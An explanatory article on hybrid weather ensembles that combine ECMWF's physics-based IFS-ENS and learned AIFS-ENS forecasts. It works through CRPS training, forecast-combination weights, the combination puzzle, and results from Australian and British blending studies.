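# Hybrid ensembles of physics-based and learned weather models: when combining them improves forecasts and when it underestimates extremes

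## What is combined in a hybrid ensemble?

A hybrid ensemble combines weather forecasts for the same days from two kinds of model. A physics-based model computes the weather from the equations of the atmosphere. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, and it predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one without solving those equations. Weather services relied on physics-based models alone for more than half a century. Since 2022, learned models have matched or passed them on most standard accuracy scores with a small fraction of the computation. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 published studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They found that learned models mostly do better on the tracks of tropical cyclones and on many hot and cold spells, while physics-based models are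 generally still better on the strength of very intense events and on record-breaking events.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre whose global forecasts many national weather services use, runs both a physics-based and a learned ensemble. The physics-based one, IFS-ENS, is named after the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The learned one, AIFS-ENS, is named after the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System and went into daily operation beside the IFS on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Since both ensembles cover the same days, using them together is an obvious thing to try. Whether it helps depends a good deal on how forecasters combine them, because "hybrid" covers quite different methods.

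### Forecasts from equations

Every forecast starts from an estimate of current weather conditions, called the analysis. ECMWF produces its analysis by merging observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short-range forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

The model then calculates how temperature, wind, humidity and pressure change in each box of a grid over a short interval, and repeats the calculation from the new state. IFS-ENS uses boxes about 9 km wide, 137 vertical layers and a time step of 450 seconds (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*). A 15-day forecast therefore takes 2,880 steps. The physics-based models in an international comparison have grid spacings from roughly 7 to 20 km and time steps from 25 to 450 seconds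 (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*).

A physics-based model has to approximate anything smaller than a grid box. A thunderstorm's updraught may be only a kilometre or two across, too small for a 9 km grid to resolve, so the model uses a scheme to estimate how much air rises and how much rain falls from the average conditions in the box. In the older IFS, convective rain (the showery kind that rising warm air produces) tended to stay where it formed, whereas real showers drift inland from the sea. The version that went live in May 2026 passes much of this rain to a separate cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it and some of it can evaporate. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, report smaller rain errors against radar over Europe and the United States, but also about 1% more rain overall and a small shift toward lighter amounts. Because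 the rain in a physics-based forecast is partly an estimate, it cannot serve as the truth for judging a learned model.

### Why centres run many forecasts at once

A single forecast does not show how wrong it is likely to be. The analysis it starts from always contains small errors, which grow as the forecast runs, faster on some days than on others. Centres therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts, called members, for the same period, each with a slightly different start. For IFS-ENS, ECMWF runs 50 altered members. Their starting states come partly from a set of parallel analyses and partly from patterns of initial error that grow especially fast. ECMWF also varies the approximated physics at random during the run.

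If 15 of the 50 members give more than 20 mm of rain in a town, the raw forecast probability is 30%. Forecasters also use the ensemble mean, the average of all members at each place and time. The mean usually has a smaller error than any one member, but it is smoother than real weather.

An ensemble is useful only if the differences between its members reflect the uncertainty in the forecast. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for a well-calibrated ensemble. The standard deviation of the members (the spread) should, on average, match the typical error of the ensemble mean, and events with a forecast probability of 30%, for example, should happen about 30% of the time.

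Running a physics-based ensemble takes a lot of computing time. Alexe, Lang and colleagues report in *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* that one 15-day IFS member takes about an hour on 96 processors, while an early learned member takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics chip. The learned model ran on a coarser grid, about 111 km compared with 9 km for the IFS, but the gap is wide enough that it would still be faster after allowing for this difference.

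### Forecasts from past weather

Most learned global models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by feeding observations from past decades into one fixed version of its forecasting system. The result covers the whole globe at regular time intervals on a grid of about 30 km. ERA5 therefore depends partly on a physics-based model, and so, indirectly, does any model trained on it.

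AIFS-ENS takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and outputs the state six hours ahead. During training, a computer compares this output with the ERA5 state for that hour and adjusts the network's internal numbers (229 million in the first version) to shrink the difference. Training repeats this step some hundreds of thousands of times. To forecast 15 days, ECMWF runs the network 60 times, feeding each output back in as input.

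The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, strongly affects what a learned model forecasts. Suppose that ten past situations looked the same at the start, and that 20 mm of rain followed in three of them and none in the other seven. A network that can output only one number and is trained on squared error will forecast the average, 6 mm, which fell on none of the ten days. If trained on absolute error, it will forecast the median, zero, which misses all three wet days. AIFS Single, the version of ECMWF's learned model that issues one forecast, is trained on squared error (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Fields from models trained this way lose fine detail as the forecast goes on.

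The alternative is to train for a distribution, so that the network produces a range of outcomes with the right frequencies. AIFS-ENS does this with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, Lang and colleagues write it as

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second is half the average distance between the members themselves. A lower score is better, and the score improves when members are closer to the observation or, for the same average distance from it, when they differ more from one another.

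For the same ten situations, consider a ten-member ensemble in which three members have 20 mm and seven have none. The second term is 4.2 mm. On a dry day the first term is 6 mm, so the score is 1.8 mm. On a wet day the first term is 14 mm, so the score is 9.8 mm. The score averages 4.2 mm over all ten days, compared with 8.4 mm for a forecast of 6 mm every day and 6 mm for a forecast of zero every day. The ensemble with the true frequencies has the lowest average score, which is why the score is useful as a training target.

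AIFS-ENS uses random noise to generate its members. During training, the middle layers of the network receive a different sample of noise for each member, and the network learns, by minimizing the loss, how the noise should change the forecast. In daily use, fresh noise and perturbed initial conditions from the IFS together produce 50 members and a control from one set of weights. Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that training needed only two members at a time.

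In small ensembles, such as one with two members, the plain CRPS favours members that are too close together. A "fair" version corrects this by dividing the second term by 2M(M−1) instead of 2M². But if one of two members matches the observed 11 °C exactly, the fair score is zero even when the other is at 30 °C. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% plain CRPS, which they call almost fair. It gives a score of 0.24 in this example, enough to push the outlying member back during training.

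The network was first trained for 300,000 rounds on single six-hour steps, then on two steps in a row, then on gradually longer sequences of up to twelve steps (three days). A final stage used ECMWF's recent operational analyses, because the daily forecasts start from those rather than ERA5.

The AIFS-ENS in use today is version 2, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then on operational analyses for 2018 to 2024. Training took about a week on 32 GPUs, according to the *AIFS ENS v2* model card. The loss has also changed. A score computed point by point doesn't measure whether neighbouring points form a believable pattern, so Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, proposed a loss that also works by scale. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast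 models* (2026) describes the general approach. The method smooths each field heavily to get the broadest band, takes what a lighter smoothing adds as the next band, and continues down to the finest detail. It then scores each band separately and adds the scores with chosen weights.

Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, can produce a distribution of forecasts without CRPS training. They generate each forecast by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. ECMWF's diffusion model needed 20 rounds of noise removal for each 12-hour step, or 600 for a 15-day forecast, compared with 60 calls for its CRPS-trained model. Lang and Magnusson report that the CRPS-trained model was also more accurate in ECMWF's tests.

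AIFS-ENS begins each forecast from the IFS analysis, so the learned half of ECMWF's pair isn't independent of the physics-based half. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tried running version 1 from the upgraded IFS's analyses, errors in its near-surface temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore had to change both systems on the same day.

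### Four ways to combine them

The simplest method is pooling, which puts the members of both ensembles into one set or averages their probabilities. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, averaged the probabilities from AIFS-ENS and MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's fine-grid ensemble for the United Kingdom. For each of 41 temperatures from −10 °C to 30 °C, they calculated the share of each ensemble's members above that value. They averaged the two shares, giving 80% of the weight to whichever system was more accurate at that forecast range and 20% to the other.

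The weights can substantially change the blended probability. Suppose 9 of the 18 MOGREPS-UK members and 40 of the 50 AIFS-ENS members exceed 10 °C. Giving MOGREPS-UK 80% of the weight produces a blended probability of 56%. Weighting all 68 members equally gives 72%, because AIFS-ENS then has more weight simply by having more members.

A weighted average of fields merges the forecast maps into one map, whereas pooling keeps each forecast as a separate possibility. If one model forecasts 12 °C and another 18 °C, an equally weighted average gives 15 °C, while pooling keeps both values. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a weighted average to combine three learned models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast and the IFS-ENS mean. A small neural network uses the initial state of the atmosphere to set the weights for each grid point and forecast range,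 then adds a correction. The result is a single best estimate with no spread.

Learned correction, the third approach, starts from a finished physics-based forecast and corrects its systematic errors. Statisticians call this post-processing, and it is much older than learned weather models. A standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used for temperature. EMOS replaces the ensemble members with a bell curve whose mean is a₀ + a₁ × (ensemble mean) and whose variance is b₀ + b₁ × (ensemble variance). It chooses the four coefficients that gave the lowest CRPS on past forecasts. If the ensemble were always one degree too cold, a₀ and a₁ would both be 1.

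Rain needs a more flexible method, since most days have none and a few have a great deal. ECMWF's ecPoint system corrects IFS rainfall with decision trees, which sort forecasts by weather situation. ECMWF (2026) recalibrates the trees with each new IFS version, since a correction fitted to one version may not fit the next. Neural networks can do the same job with many more inputs, and this kind of work was the largest group of hybrid studies in the review by Messori and colleagues. Learned forecasts can be corrected too. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also applied EMOS to AIFS-ENS before blending, and again to the blend.

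Those three methods all work on the models' output. Nudging instead acts on the physics-based model as it runs, pulling it toward a learned forecast. Spectral nudging pulls only the broadest waves of the atmosphere. Polichtchouk and colleagues nudged each of the 50 IFS members toward its own AIFS-ENS partner, limiting the pull to waves longer than about 2,000 km and to the atmosphere below the tropopause (the top of the layer where most weather happens). The physics-based model still produces the storms, fronts and rain. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the three nudged systems (from Canada, Britain and ECMWF) use similar limits of 2,000 to 2,500 km. A related but looser method runs a regional physics-based model with a learned global forecast supplying the weather at its edges.

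"Hybrid" can also mean a single model with a physics core and learned components, rather than an ensemble of physics-based and learned models. NeuralGCM, for example, joins a solver for the atmosphere's motion to a learned module for the remaining physics.

### How forecasters keep score

Each score compares a forecast with station measurements or an analysis, which stand in for the truth. An analysis contains some of the errors of the model used to produce it, so a centre's model scores better than it should against that centre's own analysis. To avoid this bias, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues score every model against the analyses of several centres.

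Bias is the average of forecast minus observed values. If the errors on four days are +1, +3, −1 and +1 °C, the bias is +1 °C. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, about 1.7 °C in this example. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Subtracting the bias from all four forecasts leaves errors of 0, +2, −2 and 0 °C and lowers the RMSE to about 1.4 °C. This simple correction removes only the part of the RMSE that comes from bias.

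The first check on an ensemble is whether its spread matches its error. If the members typically differ from their mean by 1 °C but the mean is typically off by 2 °C, the ensemble is overconfident, and the real temperature will fall outside its range too often. Lang and Magnusson report the opposite problem in version 1 of AIFS-ENS, which had more spread than error for a range of upper-air variables. They think this is probably because it used the starting perturbations of the IFS, whose forecasts have larger errors and so need larger perturbations.

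CRPS measures the error of the whole forecast distribution, and for a single-valued forecast it reduces to the absolute error. It equals the squared difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below a threshold and the outcome (one if the observation did so, zero if not), added up over all possible thresholds. The squared difference at one threshold is the Brier score. If the 56% forecast of more than 10 °C comes true, its Brier score is (0.56 − 1)², or about 0.19. Percentage improvements usually mean one minus the ratio of two average scores, so a system with a CRPS of 0.9 °C is 10% better than one with 1.0 °C.

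Warnings need scores that count events. Pick a threshold, such as 50 mm of rain in a day, and sort the cases into hits (forecast and observed), misses (observed only) and false alarms (forecast only). The hit rate is hits divided by all observed events. The critical success index (CSI) divides hits by hits, misses and false alarms together. Frequency bias is the number of forecast events divided by the number observed, with 1 as the ideal. Here are three made-up models on the same ten days of heavy rain:

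| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | CSI | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Model B correctly forecasts more of the events than Model A, but only by forecasting heavy rain nearly twice as often as it occurs. Model C forecasts heavy rain exactly as often as it occurs, but is wrong every time. A frequency bias below 1, like A's, is the clearest sign that a forecast has too few heavy events, but a bias of 1, like C's, does not guarantee that the rain is in the right place.

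## Why can an average beat its best member?

If one forecast is 2 °C too warm and another is 1 °C too cold, their average is 0.5 °C too warm, which is closer to the truth than either. If both are too warm, by 2 °C and 1 °C, their average is 1.5 °C too warm, which is worse than the better forecast. Averaging helps when the errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth and neither forecast is much worse than the other.

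Averaging does not reduce a bias that both forecasts share. If both are always a degree too cold, their average is also a degree too cold. We assume for now that neither forecast is biased, which leaves only the errors that change from day to day.

### The error of a weighted average

Call the errors of the two forecasts on a given day e₁ and e₂. If forecast 1 has weight w and forecast 2 has weight 1 − w, the error of the weighted average is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. The square of this is

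w²e₁² + (1 − w)²e₂² + 2w(1 − w)e₁e₂

Now take the mean over many days. The mean of e₁² is s₁², where s₁ is the standard deviation of the first forecast's error, and the mean of e₂² is s₂². The mean of the product e₁e₂ is r s₁s₂, where r is the correlation between the errors. The error variance of the weighted average is therefore

V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w) r s₁s₂

Suppose the stronger forecast has a typical error of 2.0 °C and the weaker one 2.4 °C. With equal weights, V is 2.44 + 2.4r, and the typical error of the average is the square root of V. The last two columns of the table use the best possible weights, calculated with a formula explained below.

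| Correlation r | Error with equal weights (°C) | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Error with best weights (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.78 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.97 | 0.28 | 1.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.14 | −0.29 | 1.98 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is r = 0.3, their equal average has a clearly smaller error than the stronger forecast. At r = 0.6 the gain has almost gone, and at r = 0.9 the average is worse than the stronger forecast. The average and the stronger forecast are equally accurate at r = 0.65, but this threshold also depends on the gap in accuracy between the two forecasts. If the weaker forecast had a typical error above about 3.5 °C, an equal average would be less accurate than the stronger forecast even if the two forecasts' errors were uncorrelated.

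Forecasts of the same weather usually have related errors. IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS both start from the IFS analysis, so if the analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both forecasts start with it there. These shared errors limit how much adding more models can help. If n forecasts each have error standard deviation s, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the error variance of their plain average is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With s = 2.0 °C and r = 0.6, the error standard deviation is 1.79 °C for two forecasts and 1.65 °C for five, and it never drops below 1.55 °C however many are added.

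### The best weights

Plotted against w, V(w) is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

w* = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

This result goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), in which Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They argued against discarding the worse forecast because it nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use data that the better forecast leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the variables. Bates and Granger warned that a different assumption does not always make the combination better than its best member. That warning mostly applies to ECMWF's two systems, which differ mainly in how they produce forecasts from the same analysis.

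The weight on the weaker forecast is

1 − w* = s₁(s₁ − r s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, which is always positive, so the weight is positive only if r is below s₁/s₂. In the example, s₁/s₂ is 0.83.

The reason for this threshold can be seen on days when the stronger forecast is 1 °C too warm. On those days, the weaker one is too warm by r s₂/s₁ °C on average. At r = 0.6 that is 0.72 °C, so moving a little way from the stronger forecast toward the weaker one usually brings the result closer to the truth. At r = 0.9 it is 1.08 °C, so the weaker forecast tends to be even further off in the same direction, and the best combination lies on the opposite side of the stronger forecast from the weaker one. For example, if the stronger forecast is 15 °C and the weaker one 16 °C, the best combination is about 14.7 °C.

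Negative weights like this one are correct in theory but fragile. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that they appear when the errors are highly correlated, and that the formula is very unstable when the two forecasts are also about equally accurate. In the example, estimating r as 0.80 would give the weaker forecast a weight of 0.08, while estimating it as 0.95 would give −0.88. In such cases, setting negative weights to zero often improves the result because it makes the weights more stable, although Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cutoff.

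### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The best weights in the table assume that the forecaster knows s₁, s₂ and r exactly. In practice, forecasters estimate these values from past cases, and plain averages do remarkably well against the resulting weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found this repeatedly. The economists Stock and Watson named it the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

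Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, put it down to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of cases. The size of that effect is easy to work out, because the variance formula can also take the form

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × d²

where d² is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the example at r = 0.6, d² is 4.0 and the best weight on the stronger forecast is 0.72. Equal weights miss this by 0.22, which adds 0.22² × 4.0, or 0.19, to the error variance. An estimated weight may be right on average, but it scatters around 0.72 from one set of past cases to the next. If its standard deviation is 0.22, it also adds 0.19, and all the work of estimating it has gained nothing.

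Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this extra term equals the variance of the weight times d² when the weight is independent of the forecasts. If the two are correlated, which is likely when both come from the same data, the combination can be biased even though neither member is. The best combination is guaranteed to be at least as good as each member when the weights are fixed and known, but not when they are estimated.

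A combination with an estimated weight needs about twenty past cases to match the plain average. By the usual large-sample approximation, a weight estimated from n independent cases has a variance of about V(w*)/(n d²), here 0.92/n, so its standard deviation drops to 0.22 at around 19 cases. With only ten cases, the estimated combination has a typical error of about 2.01 °C, slightly worse than the stronger forecast alone, while the plain average stays at 1.97 °C.

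Twenty independent cases may take months to collect, because the same weather pattern can persist for a week, which makes errors on neighbouring days related. Forecasters also want separate weights for each place, season and forecast range. ECMWF replaced both of its ensembles in May 2026, so weights fitted to the old pair may not suit the new one. In their review, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recommend simple averages when the record is short or the behaviour of the data has changed.

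An option between equal weights and the full formula is to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by the inverse of its squared error, which is common advice that Smith and Wallis support. In the example, this puts 59% on the stronger forecast and gives an error of 1.94 °C at r = 0.6, achieving about two thirds of the reduction in error variance possible by moving from equal weights to the best ones. When the forecasts are too alike, however, the average is still worse than the stronger forecast alone, with an error of 2.11 °C at r = 0.9.

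Another option is to pull the estimated weights part of the way toward equality. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, choose how far to pull by minimising the squared error of the combined forecast. In their tests on US stock returns, the mixed weights beat a benchmark based on the historical average at a one-month horizon, while equal weights and estimated weights each did worse than the benchmark. At horizons of a year or more, estimated weights that emphasised recent errors or included a bias correction did best. Stock returns are much harder to predict than tomorrow's temperature, so these horizons are a poor guide to weather forecasting, but the method would work the same way.

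Feng and colleagues also give the exact condition under which equal weights are best. Each forecast's error variance plus its error covariances with all the others must come to the same total, where a covariance is r times the two standard deviations. For example, suppose two similar forecasts have error variances of 4 and a covariance of 3, and a third, less accurate one has an error variance of 5 and a covariance of 2 with each of them. All three totals are 9, so the third forecast should get a third of the weight. Although it is the least accurate, its errors have less in common with the rest. The average of all three has a typical error of 1.73 °C, compared with 2.0 °C for each of the two better forecasts.

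*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another explanation of the puzzle. It argues that standard tests can't tell estimated weights and equal weights apart, because variability in the underlying models is much larger than the differences that come from the weights. The two explanations are compatible. The parabola is almost flat near its lowest point, so a moderate mistake in the weight adds little error, and getting the weight exactly right gains little. The difference between 1.97 °C and 1.92 °C in the example would be hard to detect in one winter of forecasts.

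Learned weights can beat a plain average when there is a lot of data to learn them from. In the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series of many kinds, a plain average came third on the yearly series. The method that came second overall learned its weights across all the series instead of fitting them separately to each one.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues avoided most of the estimation problem in their British temperature blends by using a fixed 80/20 split. They chose which model got the 80% by comparing scores over the evaluation period itself, which gives the blend a slight advantage that a real-time forecaster would not have. They also point out that a fixed split can make the forecast jump at the lead time where the two models swap weights. The Met Office avoids this in daily use by changing the weights gradually.

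### Averaging probabilities

A pool of two ensembles averages probabilities rather than temperatures, but almost the same algebra applies. Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the probabilities that the two ensembles assign to a temperature of t or below. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues derive the pool's CRPS as follows.

1. At each threshold t, the error e₁(t) is F₁(t) minus the outcome, which is one if the observed temperature is t or below and zero otherwise. The error e₂(t) is the same for the other ensemble.
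2. The pool's probability is wF₁(t) + (1 − w)F₂(t), so its error is we₁(t) + (1 − w)e₂(t).
3. The square of that error equals we₁² + (1 − w)e₂² − w(1 − w)(e₁ − e₂)², as multiplying out both sides confirms.
4. Adding up over all thresholds turns each squared error into a CRPS.

The result is

CRPS(pool) = w CRPS₁ + (1 − w) CRPS₂ − w(1 − w)D

where D is the squared difference between F₁ and F₂, added up over all thresholds. The first two terms are the weighted mean of the members' scores. The last is the diversity term. With more than two systems there is one such term for each pair, with the product of the two weights in front.

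The outcome cancels when e₂ is subtracted from e₁, so D depends only on the forecasts, and a forecaster can calculate it in advance. Suppose every member of one ensemble forecasts 12 °C and every member of the other forecasts 18 °C. D is then 6 °C, and with equal weights the diversity term is 1.5 °C. If the temperature is 14 °C, the ensembles score 2 and 4, with a mean of 3, and the pool scores 1.5, better than both. If it is 20 °C, the ensembles score 8 and 2, and the pool scores 3.5, which is again 1.5 better than their mean but worse than the better ensemble.

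So a pool with positive weights always does at least as well as the weighted mean of its members' scores. Beating the best member is harder. If S₁ and S₂ are the average scores of the better and the weaker system, and D is now the average over many days, the best weight on the better system is

w* = 1/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/(2D)

The weaker system gets a positive weight only if the gap between the scores is smaller than D. This condition corresponds to the threshold r < s₁/s₂ for single values. An 80/20 split is ideal only if the gap is 60% of D, and if the gap is smaller, the weaker system should have more than 20%. In the British blends, the diversity term equaled roughly a tenth of the score two days ahead.

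Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the same decomposition holds for a family of scores that includes the squared error and the Brier score. It does not hold for the absolute error. If forecasts of 12 °C and 18 °C are averaged to 15 °C and the temperature is 20 °C, the absolute error of the average is 5 °C, exactly the mean of the members' errors. Under that score, averaging two forecasts improves on the members' mean error only on days when the truth falls between them.

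Disagreement between the members can also make a pool underconfident. Krüger shows that this happens when every ensemble in the pool is realistic, meaning that its average score matches the score expected if its own probabilities were right. Disagreement both widens the pool's range of outcomes and improves its score, so the pool is better than its width implies. The mismatch is twice the average diversity term. The extra width can help when the ensembles are too narrow, but when they are well calibrated, the pool needs another correction. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues applied a second correction with EMOS after pooling, which improved the blend further, mostly at short range.

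### The "no-harm" argument

Wang and colleagues argue that the best combination of the kind *TaiJi* uses, with weights that change with the weather and an added correction, can't have a larger expected error than the best member. Setting one forecast's weight to one, and the other weights and the correction to zero, reproduces that forecast exactly, so each member is itself one of the available combinations.

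Combining models can help more when the best member changes with the weather. Suppose one model is better on calm days and another on stormy days. A combiner that detects the type of day can switch between them, which fixed weights can't do, and on average it will beat both.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, partly because it covers only the loss that the combiner minimises. TaiJi's training minimises the absolute error, so the guarantee does not extend to the RMSE or to scores for heavy rain. In the earlier example of 20 mm of rain on three days in ten, a forecast that is always dry has a mean absolute error of 6 mm. A model that forecasts 20 mm on three days but gets only one of them right has a mean absolute error of 8 mm, so replacing it with the dry forecast reduces the error that training minimises.

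The other reason is that the argument applies to the ideal combiner, and the trained network may fall well short of it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments give an idea of how much this matters. They trained versions of TaiJi with different limits on the weights. In principle, the ideal combiner is the same for all these versions, because the correction in the formula can be any function of the forecasts and the starting state and so could make up for any limit on the weights. But the trained networks differed in accuracy. For temperature near the ground, averaged over forecasts from 12 hours to 10 days ahead, the RMSE was 1.20 °C with unrestricted weights and 1.26 °C with weights between zero and one. Unrestricted weights, which can be negative, were best for all eight variables tested.

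## How much do measured forecasts improve?

In each test described here, a combination of physics-based and learned forecasts scored better on average than its best member, at least for temperature and wind. The size of the improvement is harder to determine because some studies compare the combination with the average score of its members and others with the best member, which is a tougher test. A combination also improves slightly just by having more members, whatever model they come from. Most of the tests leave out rain, so they are a poor guide to how well combinations forecast heavy rain.

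### One learned forecast in an Australian blend

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology corrects and blends its forecasts with IMPROVER, a system that the Met Office also uses. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used IMPROVER to measure what the single-forecast version of AIFS, a learned model, adds to two forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, IFS-ENS and HRES. HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. They tested forecasts of temperature, dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) and wind speed up to ten days ahead at 569 weather stations, from April to late July 2024.

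Before blending, IMPROVER corrected each forecast's recurring errors using the previous 30 days, then turned every forecast into probabilities. Counting members works for IFS-ENS, but with a single forecast, a value of 10.2 °C would give a 100% chance of more than 10 °C, which is far too certain. For single forecasts, IMPROVER instead assigned a probability between 0 and 1 based on how far the value was from the threshold. Finally, it adjusted the probabilities to match how often the events had happened over the previous 30 days.

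Trotta and colleagues chose the blending weights that gave the smallest squared error at each hour of the forecast. These weights varied sharply from hour to hour, partly because of noise, so the researchers smoothed them over the forecast range. The team split the dates into two halves and tested each half with weights chosen from the other, so that no weights were tested on the forecasts used to choose them.

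The blend of IFS-ENS and HRES was only about as accurate as the better of the two. Adding AIFS improved both the squared error and the CRPS, even where AIFS was less accurate than one of the others. Trotta and colleagues found that the three-model blend was significantly better overall than the two-model blend. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference in error between two forecasts with how much that difference varies from day to day.

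IFS-ENS and HRES are two ways of running the same model, so they tend to have similar errors, and averaging them improves the forecast little. AIFS starts from the same analysis, but its errors differ enough that including it helps. For temperature and dew point, AIFS generally had the largest weight early in the forecast.

The test covered only 16 weeks of the Australian autumn and winter and did not include rainfall. The three-model blend was also less sharp than the two-model blend, meaning that its probabilities tended to stay further from 0 and 100%. Its 12-hour forecasts were no better calibrated than those of the separate models, and the Bureau's system did not yet recalibrate the blend.

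### A learned ensemble beside a finer model

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues compared AIFS-ENS, a full learned ensemble, with MOGREPS-UK, a stronger local ensemble. They used AIFS-ENS on a grid of about 28 km, while MOGREPS-UK has 2.2 km grid boxes, small enough to represent many British hills and stretches of coast. They checked forecasts for midnight, one to five days ahead, against measurements from more than a hundred UK stations between November 2024 and January 2025.

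MOGREPS-UK was more accurate for the first four days, and AIFS-ENS was more accurate on the fifth. The 80/20 blend was more accurate than the better of the two at every forecast range, on both CRPS and RMSE. The same was true at cold, moderate and warm temperature thresholds, for wind speed, and in a further check on July 2025. One day ahead, the blend beat MOGREPS-UK at almost every station, even though AIFS-ENS was worse than MOGREPS-UK at most of them. At most stations the gain grew with forecast range, especially in central England and northern Scotland.

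Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution partly explains the improvement. Reliability means calibration, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days when the event is likely from days when it isn't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost every night, in a place with frost on 30% of nights, has perfect reliability and no resolution. The British blend was about as reliable as its better member and had better resolution than either member.

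At two days ahead, the diversity term was about 12% of the blend's score. This term is the blend's gain over the weighted mean of its members' scores, so the gain over MOGREPS-UK alone must be smaller. For example, if the blend has a CRPS of 1.00 °C, the weighted mean is 1.12 °C. If AIFS-ENS scores 25% worse than MOGREPS-UK, then MOGREPS-UK alone scores 1.07 °C and the blend beats it by about 6%. If AIFS-ENS scores 60% worse, MOGREPS-UK alone scores 1.00 °C and blending gains nothing.

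With the 25% gap, the formula for the best split gives MOGREPS-UK about 68% of the weight instead of the 80% used, but this change would probably improve the score by only another 1%.

The larger doubt is about which model got the 80%, because the study chose it using scores from the evaluation period itself. MOGREPS-UK was clearly ahead on the first days, so a forecaster working in real time would probably have made the same choice. Around day five, when another model takes the lead, the forecaster could easily have given the 80% to the wrong one. The study also scored only midnight values, which leaves out afternoon highs, and it did not test rain.

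### Why ECMWF's two ensembles gain least from each other

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues replaced AIFS-ENS with IFS-ENS, a physics-based model, to test whether it mattered that the second model was a learned one. Adding IFS-ENS to MOGREPS-UK helped about as much as adding AIFS-ENS had. On its own, IFS-ENS was more accurate than AIFS-ENS at these stations at every range, but less accurate than MOGREPS-UK until day five.

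At almost every forecast range, the blend of IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS gave worse forecasts than the two blends that included MOGREPS-UK. At two days, its diversity term was about 9% of its score, compared with 11% for MOGREPS-UK with IFS-ENS and 12% for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-ENS. Dividing these percentages by 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) gives D, the distance between the two ensembles' probability distributions, as a share of the blend's score. D is about 56% for the two ECMWF ensembles and 75% for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-ENS, so the ECMWF ensembles are more alike but still differ considerably.

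The accuracy of the members mattered more than this difference. At short range, MOGREPS-UK is the best of the three over Britain, so a blend without it has less accurate members on average. This is also why the step from 11% to 12% hardly changed the overall score.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute the similarity to the models' shared history. AIFS-ENS learned from ERA5, itself partly a product of the IFS, while the Met Office developed MOGREPS-UK separately, from its own Unified Model. The shared starting analysis must also contribute. The study's data preparation may account for some of the similarity too. It took both ECMWF ensembles from the same 28 km grid, although IFS-ENS runs at 9 km, and applied the same fixed adjustment for the height of each station, so both will have similar errors in valleys that the grid doesn't resolve. MOGREPS-UK kept its finer detail and had an adjustment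 based on the surrounding terrain.

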